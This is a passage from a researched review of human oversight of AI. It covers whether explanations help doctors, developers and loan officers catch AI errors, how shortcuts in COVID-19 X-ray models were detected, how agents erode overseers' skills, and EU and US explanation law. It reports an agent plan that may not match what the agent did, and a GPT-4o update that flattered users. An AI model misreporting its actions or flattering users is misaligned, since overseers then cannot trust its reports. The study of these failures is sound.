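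The law test result does not fit easily with Fok and Weld's account. They had classified the explanations in Bansal's experiment, which used the same kind of question, as not allowing verification. Cohen and colleagues reused expert-written explanations from that experiment, and people who saw them caught 36.2 per cent of errors. Even with the best explanations, people missed more than half of the errors. Whether people can check an answer seems to depend on how the explanation is written as well as on the task, which makes the account harder to apply to a system before it has been tested.

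### Declining to look

Both accounts assume that people want the right answer if getting it takes little enough effort. In an experiment described in *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), Alex Chan of Harvard Business School tested what happens when an explanation might be unwelcome. Participants acted as loan officers and decided whether a private lender should approve one or both of two real $10,000 loans. Some received a fixed payment, while others earned money only if the loans were repaid. Before deciding, participants chose whether to see an AI's prediction of default risk and an explanation of it.

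The explanations could reveal that the AI treated women and non-white applicants as riskier. According to *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants who learned this were more likely to override the AI's most profitable recommendation. But participants whose pay depended on repayment sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI* puts the increase in avoidance at 8.8 percentage points, or 19.5 per cent, which implies a rise from about 45 to 54 per cent.

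The effect faded when the explanation was presented as purely financial or left out the applicants' demographics, so effort alone can't account for it. The participants seem to have preferred not to know about the discrimination because knowing would have made the profitable choice harder to justify. A bank that rewards its staff for repaid loans should not rely on them to discover bias by requesting explanations.

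In a second experiment, participants neglected explanations for a more innocent reason. They failed to think through how an explanation could change their decision, so they undervalued explanations even when these would have improved accuracy.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Designers can try to make people check answers they would otherwise accept, but the results are mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that the interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the studies tested novices, so they provide little evidence about doctors or judges.

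Cognitive forcing, the best-known approach, interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient correctly 75 per cent of the time and explained its suggested replacements. The study tested three forcing designs, which made participants decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

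| | No AI | Explained advice | Explained advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people corrected, but did not improve their overall accuracy. These figures imply that their accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72 to 67 per cent. Forcing is therefore worthwhile where following a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one. But people who worked without AI still did far better on the meals that the AI got wrong, so forcing removed only part of the harm from bad advice. The three designs did about equally well.

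Forcing helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding mental work improved from 2 to 11 per cent with forcing on the full task, which required both finding the right ingredient and choosing the best replacement. Others improved from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be chance. Participants also tended to trust and like a design less when they performed better with it on the AI's errors. A hospital that chose an interface based on its doctors' preferences might therefore choose the one with which they catch the fewest AI errors.

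Forcing also takes time. A 30-second wait on each of 100 scans would add 50 minutes to a radiologist's day. Deciding first adds little time if she would have read the scan anyway, but it loses any time the AI was supposed to save. It can also entrench a mistake. Spillner and colleagues found that the longer people had spent on their first answer, the less likely they were to change it when the AI disagreed. Deciding first had no benefit in an experiment on heart sounds, and mixed results in the apartment studies by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues.

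A milder alternative is to encourage people to question the AI. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to do this. Results from working loan officers are a better guide to real use than results from people judging photographs of meals.

Designers could also save time by asking for a person's judgement only when the AI's confidence is low. Cohen and colleagues estimated the effect of this on their visual puzzles by taking the answers of the group that saw probabilities and substituting the AI's answer wherever its top two probabilities were far apart. Accuracy rose from 60.5 to 69.5 per cent, but the share of errors caught fell from 37.5 to 31.2 per cent. The rule can't catch errors the AI makes with high confidence, and nobody has tested it on a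 new group of people.

### Rival answers, evidence and smaller questions

An AI can present the case for several answers and let the person choose, instead of recommending one. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a version of this on the questions about which GPT-5-mini was least confident. People saw its two most likely answers with a brief explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4 per cent without help to 38.3 per cent, slightly above the AI's own 37.7. But seeing a rival answer mostly helped people find the AI's right answers rather than catch its errors. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and by only 5.3 where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

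Splitting the task had more varied results. The AI divided each question into parts and answered them, people also answered the parts where its confidence was below 80 per cent, and the AI combined all the answers into a final one. Accuracy was higher than that of people working without help by 25 points on questions about long texts, 18 on very hard academic questions and 10 on factual research, but it did not rise on three tests of detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the parts dealt with a conversation's topic rather than whether someone in it was deceiving. Splitting might also fail to help with a diagnosis that depends on how several findings fit together.

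Another approach is to give people the evidence itself. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on factual claims. They could open the two documents the AI had used, and some also saw a written explanation. Participants named the documents as the most useful source whether the AI was right or wrong. But they used the documents less when they had an explanation, and those who trusted the AI more tended to rely on the explanation.

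This suggests that an explanation can draw attention away from better evidence. It supports showing documents less strongly than a count of caught errors would, because it rests on what people said had helped them. The documents also took time to read. In early trials people concentrated on them so much that they neglected the AI's output, so the researchers changed the task and limited people to five minutes per claim. Few doctors could spend that long on every alert. If the evidence is behind a link, many people won't open it. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants clicked on a source only 22 to 28 per cent of the time.

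A contrastive explanation starts from the answer the person would probably have given and explains why the AI's answer is better. It is shorter than a full justification and addresses the likely misunderstanding. In 2024, Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared contrastive with ordinary explanations in an experiment with 628 people. Those who saw contrastive explanations became better at making similar decisions on their own, and were no less accurate while they had the AI's help. But the experiment measured what people learned, which is different from whether they notice a wrong recommendation, and a contrastive explanation of a wrong answer could lead someone to abandon a right one.

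### Reviewing decisions afterwards

The designs so far take up a doctor's time while a patient is waiting. A structured after-action review, which researchers adapted from the US Army's post-exercise debriefings, takes place later. A reviewer goes through an AI's past decisions one at a time, with the system's explanations at hand, and writes down what should have happened, what did happen and why.

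Roli Khanna and colleagues tested the procedure in 2022 with people who knew strategy games and had to find the faults in an AI that played one. Those who followed the procedure were, on average, almost six times as likely to find any given fault as the others, and they described the faults more precisely. Explanations have helped much less in most experiments on single decisions. The participants in this study were looking for faults and had time to compare cases.

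The review can't protect the patients whose cases it covers, because they have already been treated. It is also too slow to apply to every case. A hospital could instead have a few doctors review a sample of past cases, including some the AI got wrong, and warn their colleagues about the kinds of patients it fails on.

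## Whether people notice that a system no longer fits its setting

A warning about which patients a system fails on is correct only until the patients, the equipment or the system changes. Statistical monitoring can detect some of these changes, but the people who build and use the system may have to notice the rest. Explanations ought to help them. If a heat map highlights the corner of an X-ray instead of the lungs, the person reading the X-ray has reason to doubt the diagnosis before anyone knows whether it was right.

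### Developers looking for shortcuts

In 2020 several research groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks to find out what they responded to. In the usual training data, the X-rays with COVID-19 came from online sources such as figures in scientific papers, and those without it came from a single American hospital, so a network could use any difference between the two collections as a shortcut to the answer. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

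Saliency maps suggested why, as they often highlighted the marker that shows left and right, which looked different in the two collections, and arrows drawn on the published images. The researchers also used a generative adversarial network. They trained one network to make X-rays without COVID-19 look like X-rays with it, and another to tell the altered images from real ones. The first network made the lungs cloudier, as the disease does, but it also changed the markers and the edges of the image.

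DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers between X-rays with and without COVID-19. The predicted odds of disease moved in the expected direction, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. This is better evidence than the maps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs too and couldn't show how much each region mattered. The researchers concluded that most of the networks' performance came from shortcuts. They consider explanations a prerequisite for clinical use because some shortcuts, such as the patient's sex, may also work at other hospitals.

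These researchers knew how the data had been put together and had seen performance drop, so they had good reason to suspect a shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when nobody suspects one. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of training pictures, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. They counted a network as defective if adding the feature to other pictures switched its answer to that class more than 85 per cent of the time.

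When an X-ray had the tag, the heat maps of defective networks highlighted it. But a developer who has never thought about tags may look only at X-rays without one and miss this sign of the defect. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone looking for it. The maps also raised false alarms by highlighting the tag when the network didn't rely on it. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the earlier tests with scrambled networks, was the best at highlighting the tag when a network did rely on it, but was also the most likely to raise a false alarm.

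Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds for use. The answers ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median answers for defective classifiers:

| Shown with the predictions | Not warned about shortcuts | Warned about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 |
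| Heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 3 | 2 |

The concept test measures how much a network's output depends on a concept the user has chosen. Only people who had both this test and a warning rejected the defective classifiers. The heat maps may have raised some doubt without a warning, since people who saw them gave defective classifiers a 3 and sound ones a 4, but a 3 would be unlikely to stop a hospital from buying a system.

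*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It argues that some post hoc explanations may be effective against unsuspected shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare them on this task. Measurements by Adebayo and colleagues give this some support. On hand X-rays without a tag, three of the four heat map methods produced only weakly similar maps for defective and sound networks. But the maps of two sound networks might differ as much, and a developer who had a sound network to compare against would simply use that network.

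Developers can also look for shortcuts in the data instead of the model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each test for one suspected shortcut, such as image sharpness or contrast. If a detective model can tell COVID-19 X-rays from the others, the shortcut is available to any network trained on them. The researchers found both shortcuts in COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. Each detective tests only for a shortcut that someone already suspected, so a collection that passes could still contain others.

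### Models biased on purpose

Clinicians see one patient at a time and usually know little about the training data, so they may depend on explanations even more than developers do. A 2023 trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians recognise a faulty AI.

Jabbour's team recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The team asked each of them to read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, look at their chest X-rays and other results, and judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. The clinicians assessed the first two patients alone, the next six with an AI's predictions, and the ninth with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The team randomly chose 226 of them to see heat maps alongside the AI's predictions.

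For three of the six patients, the predictions came from models trained to be reasonably accurate. For the other three, they came from models that the researchers had biased on purpose. One of these, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Clinicians working alone were right 73.0 per cent of the time, and their accuracy changed as follows:

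| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the biased models, which was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). The maps may have had no effect or recovered more than half of the lost accuracy, but they almost certainly did not recover all of it. According to The Hospitalist, most of the accuracy lost to the biased predictions alone was due to clinicians diagnosing conditions that the patients didn't have.

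This result is more worrying than the neurosurgeons' failure to benefit from heat maps, because they had no way to check theirs, whereas a highlighted collarbone is plainly no evidence of pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered these explanations obvious and had expected clinicians to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly. To notice this, a clinician had to know that the coloured area showed what the model had responded to, and then conclude that the prediction was worthless. Training might make that easier, but the trial did not test it. The clinicians were also fairly young and worked through a web survey. They saw only three cases with biased predictions, so they had little chance to spot a pattern. A real shortcut would usually be less obvious, though, and its heat map might cover the lungs.

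### An AI that got worse during use

A system can also fail after its users have come to trust it. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 practising physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, in four sets of ten, and classified each as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. Beforehand they read that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but the researchers had set its answers to be right for about 90 per cent of the first set, 60 per cent of the second, 50 per cent of the third and none of the fourth. The screen showed graphs of each sound but no explanation of the AI's answers. In the last set, the graphs came from a different recording, which gave participants another sign that something was wrong.

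Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent on the first ten sounds to 58 per cent on the last ten. Anyone who always followed the AI would have scored zero at the end, so participants did override much of its bad advice. But half of them also judged each sound before seeing the AI's answer, and the accuracy of those first judgements did not fall significantly. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without being asked that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed. Judging the sounds first gave no protection, as people who did so scored 52 per cent on the last ten, compared with 65 per cent for people who saw the AI's answer first.

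Participants' confidence in their own judgement fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that the advertised accuracy led them to question themselves instead of the system. Some of that doubt was reasonable. If a doctor is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, they disagree with probability

h(1 − a) + (1 − h)a.

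Suppose the doctor is right 80 per cent of the time. She will disagree on 22 per cent of cases with an AI that is 96 per cent accurate, mostly because she is wrong. With an AI that is 60 per cent accurate, she will disagree on 44 per cent. Even the better AI would disagree with her on at least four of ten cases about one time in six, so she couldn't be sure from four disagreements that the AI was performing badly. Someone who knew the right answers could be far more certain, because a 96 per cent accurate AI makes four or more errors in ten cases less than once in 2,000 times. This uncertainty doesn't explain the results at the end of the experiment, however, because an AI that is always wrong would disagree with this doctor on eight cases in ten, and a good one would almost never disagree that often.

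Real failures may be slower or more irregular than this one, and doctors normally know more about a patient than one heart sound. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers share responsibility for detecting malfunctions, because they can compare many patients without the time pressure of treating them.

### Outcomes that contradicted the AI

The heart-sound experiment gave participants no feedback on their answers, but doctors do sometimes see whether a patient recovers. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave 223 physicians such feedback. An AI had supposedly classified 60 fictitious patients as highly or less sensitive to a new drug, without explaining its classifications. For each patient, the physician saw the label, chose whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were unrelated to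 how patients responded to the drug. In one experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. In the other, with 118, the drug had no effect, and 70 per cent recovered with or without it.

| | Working drug, "highly sensitive" | Working drug, "less sensitive" | Useless drug, "highly sensitive" | Useless drug, "less sensitive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
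| Patients treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Physicians' rating of the drug (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

With the working drug, the physicians' decisions made the labels look accurate. They treated fewer of the patients labelled less sensitive, so only about 14 of those 30 recovered, compared with 19 of the 30 labelled highly sensitive. To notice that the labels were wrong, a physician had to compare recovery rates among treated patients alone, which were 70 per cent in both groups. The average physician left 13 of the "less sensitive" patients untreated, so six or seven fewer recovered than if all 30 had received the drug.

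The useless drug could not produce this illusion, because equal shares of both groups recovered. The physicians still rated it higher for patients labelled highly sensitive. Vinas and colleagues think people who see many doses and many recoveries tend to infer that the doses caused the recoveries, even if patients recover just as often without the drug.

The labels clearly influenced the physicians, but the experiments can't show that AI was the reason. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern among internet users in 2025, with labels they did not attribute to an AI. A doctor can also reasonably trust a classification over 60 patients of her own if she assumes that someone has validated it on thousands. These physicians had no information about validation, and the disease was invented. The experiments are better evidence that doctors don't check a classification against outcomes unprompted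 than that they would ignore a clear report that it had failed.

### When a better model makes decisions worse

People who get prompt feedback and know to look for errors can learn where a system fails, but an update can make that knowledge wrong. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who has learned to trust an AI's predictions about elderly patients. An update raises the AI's accuracy from 95 to 98 per cent, but the mistakes it still makes are on elderly patients, and the doctor goes on trusting its predictions about them.

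To measure this risk, they define the compatibility of an update as

(cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right).

A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors. The researchers then used an online game to test the effect on people. Players had to decide whether objects were defective, with help from an AI called Marvin that was right 80 per cent of the time. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Players could instead have the correct answer computed, but they earned nothing for it. Marvin's errors followed a rule that players could learn from the results, such as being wrong about every blue square. After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised its accuracy to 85 per cent.

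An update can cost a player most of her earnings. A player who has learned the rule accepts 80 answers in every 100, all of them right, and earns $3.20. Suppose the new version makes only 15 errors, but all on objects where she trusts it. If she plays as before, she accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong, and earns 20 cents. If the new version is instead wrong only about small blue squares, she still earns $3.20, and can earn $3.40 once she learns the new rule.

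The experiment's results matched this arithmetic. Players whose update introduced new errors did worse than players with no update, while those whose update introduced none did better. The disruption lasted until players learned the new rule, which they could do because they saw the result of every round. A doctor who learns outcomes months later, or never, would take much longer to learn a new rule.

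Ordinary training does nothing to prevent such updates. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 records and then on 5,000, to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital. The larger dataset always improved performance, but compatibility ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. Their remedy adds a penalty to the usual training error L:

L + λ · [old version was right] · L.

The bracket equals 1 if the old version got the case right and 0 otherwise, so training penalizes a new error more than one the old version also made. A larger λ makes the update more compatible. Up to a point this reduced accuracy only slightly, but the most compatible updates could be considerably less accurate. Bansal and colleagues also suggest using explanations to show users how the model has changed, though they did not test this. It seems more promising than explaining each output, because users need to learn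 the new pattern only once per update.

### Agents and the skills of their overseers

An AI agent may take many actions in one task, such as editing files, running programs and sending messages, and its user has to judge them as they happen or afterwards. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the current design of agents erodes the skills users need to do this. People who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. They also get less practice at the work they delegate, so they become worse at recognising mistakes in it. The argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare occasions when she has to take over.

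The best evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite for loss of skill is a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for finding growths. Before the introduction, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may account for some of the fall. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a finding that people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker brain connectivity, but connectivity is a poor measure of whether someone can spot an error.

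Doctors may be able to limit this loss of skill. In *Chest auscultation*, an essay on AI stethoscopes, Melbye, Rudebeck and Pasterkamp (2026) suggest that doctors compare the AI's interpretation with what they hear themselves. Half of the participants in the heart-sound experiment did roughly this and caught no more errors than the other half, but the experiment lasted only one session, so it can't show whether the habit preserves skill over years.

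Most of the evidence on agents comes from software developers. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) divide oversight into monitoring an agent as it runs, steering it, and auditing its work afterwards. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which Passi co-wrote, reports that many developers save time on audits by reading the agent's plan instead of its code, assuming that the agent did what the plan describes. A plan is in effect an explanation written in advance, and like a chain of thought, it may not match what the agent went on to do.

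Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train new versions on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans. Mitchell and colleagues give no example of this happening to an agent. In a partial precedent, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users after being trained partly on their ratings.

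Other studies of developers are more reassuring. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on 13 observations and a survey of 99 people, found that experienced developers planned the work, supervised their agents and gave them only a few tasks at a time, though they did not always read the code. Agents have become far more capable since then, so developers may delegate more. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 51 per cent of developers reported working without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. Many evidently see the danger, but the survey didn't measure whether they had kept their skills.

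Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The experiment with Marvin gives this some support, because each update can force users to relearn where the system fails. But Mitchell and colleagues cite no study that follows overseers of agents for years, so the objection remains open. The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these are necessary, but point out that a person needs attention and skill to use them, and that explanations can increase misplaced trust. The third is that well-aligned agents won't need oversight. Mitchell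 and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that training on users' preferences won't produce them if users prefer fluent, agreeable answers.

Mitchell and colleagues' proposals include regular work without AI, enforced breaks, and limits on what an agent may do without approval, so that people have fewer but more important decisions to review. They also propose planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the overseer catches, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. This would detect a decline in oversight before a real error got through, and a missed error could trigger a break or retraining. They acknowledge that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge staff instead of to support them.

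## What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, but it doesn't explicitly require anyone to count the errors that overseers catch. Most of its rules for these systems have not taken effect yet. Older laws, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and American credit rules, already give people some right to an explanation.

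| Law | Who must act | What they must do | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lenders | Give specific reasons for refusing credit | 1970s |
| GDPR | Organisations that make fully automated decisions | Give "meaningful information about the logic involved" | May 2018 |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Lenders | Explain an automated credit assessment and review it on request | 20 November 2026 |
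| Colorado SB 26-189 | Companies that use AI for consequential decisions | Explain the decision | 1 January 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 13 to 15 | Developers | Provide information, enable oversight, ensure accuracy | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for products |

### Duties to the people who use a system

The AI Act lists high-risk systems in two annexes. Annex III covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and Annex I covers products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. Most duties fall on the developer, which the Act calls the provider. The Act calls the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, the deployer.

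Under Article 13, a deployer must be able to interpret the system's outputs and use them appropriately. The developer must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances in which it may cause harm and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. The instructions must also describe any technical means of explaining outputs, but only "where applicable". A developer whose system gives no reasons for individual outputs could therefore comply. These requirements are closer to Alex John London's proposal, which relied on proven accuracy for a specified task, than to DARPA's aim that users can say "I understand why".

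Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect unexpected behaviour,
- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret outputs correctly,
- disregard or reverse an output,
- stop the system.

Article 26 adds that deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

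The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed these duties by 16 months for the uses in Annex III and by a year for products. The European Commission may also limit some of the duties for products if existing safety law protects people at least as well, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify which duties. A weaker duty already requires developers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but the amended text states that they need not guarantee any particular level of it.

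A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. For private companies the exemption has no end date, so an employer with an old hiring model has a reason not to redesign it, even if applicants have changed and the model needs it.

### Explanations for the people affected

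Article 86 of the AI Act gives people subject to a decision based on an Annex III system the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A patient whose doctor relied on an AI medical device has this right only if the use also appears in Annex III, as the triage of emergency patients does.

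The Digital Omnibus did not postpone the right to an explanation in Article 86, so the right has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk don't apply to Annex III uses until December 2027, so the right probably has little practical effect before then.

Article 86 also doesn't apply where another EU law provides the same right. Górski's *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) concludes that it doesn't cover credit, because the Consumer Credit Directive already provides that right. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), applicants can request human involvement, a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give their own view, and a review under that directive. The directive applies whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data.

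The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply more narrowly, because they cover only decisions "based solely" on automated processing. A bank could apparently escape them by having an employee approve every refusal. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, which held that a credit score calculated by an agency itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

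Lawyers also disagreed about whether "meaningful information about the logic involved" means a general description of the system or an explanation of one person's result. Górski cites an appeal court in Amsterdam that required only the weights a system gives to each factor across all cases. An applicant given these weights might learn that income usually counts for half the score, but not that she was refused because of her credit history.

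### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of this dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman, known in the judgment as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough. She complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet replied that its method was a trade secret.

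In 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had broken the law. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which did not help her understand her score. The information it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good. CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although it had added nothing since the ruling. She went to court again, and the judges asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed:

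- the personal data it had used,
- the mathematical formula,
- the value it had assigned to CK for each factor,
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR requires all this.

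The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used to reach the result. The judges derived this from the purpose of the right, which is to help people effectively use their other GDPR rights to give their view of an automated decision and to contest it. They can't do either effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision.

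The judges held that an algorithm alone is not enough because it is not concise or intelligible. A description of every step fails for the same reason. For a model made of 1,000 decision trees, a full description would list the path through each tree. An applicant could read all 1,000 paths and still not know whether her age or her address had counted more. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse a company from explaining it.

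The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. They left the Vienna court to decide whether this was enough. Dun & Bradstreet would also have to explain why the assessment behind the refusal differed from the favourable one it had reported to CK.

The words "actually applied" in effect require an explanation to be faithful to the model, though the judges did not use that term. The explanation must also be simple, and post hoc methods such as LIME have trouble producing explanations that are both. Before the judgment, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) had similarly found, in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, that current methods did not fully meet the requirements they derived from several fields of European law, particularly on correctness. A lender that uses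 a short points system can give a simple and faithful explanation much more easily, so the ruling gives lenders a reason to prefer readable models, though it does not require them.

The Court of Justice rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access to information whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must now give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. This helps address the Vienna judges' concern that a company could give a false explanation without anyone knowing. CK has a separate right to check that her personal data are correct, but the ruling does not guarantee her the means to recalculate her score.

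Dun & Bradstreet had calculated the score, while the phone company issued the refusal. This division of roles is common, and Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation with the duty to explain often doesn't hold the evidence it needs. An employer that rents a hiring tool may know only that an applicant scored 41 out of 100. To explain the score, it would need to secure the supplier's help in their contract before any applicant complains.

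### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law gives people no general right to an explanation of automated decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. The official commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and allows a lender to write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

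The commentary also describes two acceptable ways of choosing the reasons when a lender uses a points system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. Suppose the pass mark is 80 and an applicant scores 60:

| | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
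| Income | 20 | 25 | 35 |
| Debts | 10 | 22 | 18 |
| Payment history | 30 | 35 | 33 |

Her main problem is her debts by the first method, where she is 12 points short, and her income by the second, where she is 15 points short. Both answers are faithful to the model, and the lender may give either. The choice of comparison group has the same effect as the choice of baseline in integrated gradients. A neural network has no points to compare, so the lender also has to choose an attribution method, and these methods often disagree.

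In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces these rules, published circulars warning lenders that a model's complexity did not excuse them from explaining their decisions. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the bureau withdrew the circulars on 12 May 2025, but the statute still requires lenders to give specific reasons, even when their models are opaque. Lenders now have less official guidance on how to do so. The Colorado law that takes effect in January will require explanations for other consequential decisions.

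### Approval for systems that change

None of these laws requires a system to adapt by itself. Article 15 of the AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. A developer whose model loses accuracy has to respond, but can choose how.

For systems that keep learning after sale, Article 15 requires developers to eliminate feedback loops or reduce them as far as possible. A feedback loop arises when biased outputs influence the data the system later learns from. Developers must also guard against attacks such as planting malicious training data.

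A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment of whether the system complies with the Act. Under Article 43, however, a change to a system that keeps learning does not count as substantial if the developer specified the change and its effect on performance at the first assessment and included both in the technical documentation.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for medical devices, the predetermined change control plan. Congress put these plans on a statutory footing in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices two years later. Take a hypothetical program that flags collapsed lungs on X-rays from two makes of scanner, whose developer expects to add a third. The steps are roughly:

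1. **Describe the change.** The developer will retrain the model so that it also works with the third make. The program's intended use stays the same. The plan specifies whether the update will be automatic, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
2. **Write the protocol.** This covers how the developer will collect and label new X-rays, retrain the model, test it and release it. It might require the program to find 90 per cent of collapsed lungs on the new scanner, and to do no worse than before on the old ones.
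3. **Assess the impact.** The developer sets out the benefits and risks of the change, such as new errors on the old scanners, and how the protocol controls them.
4. **Apply.** The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to market the device, and authorises both together.
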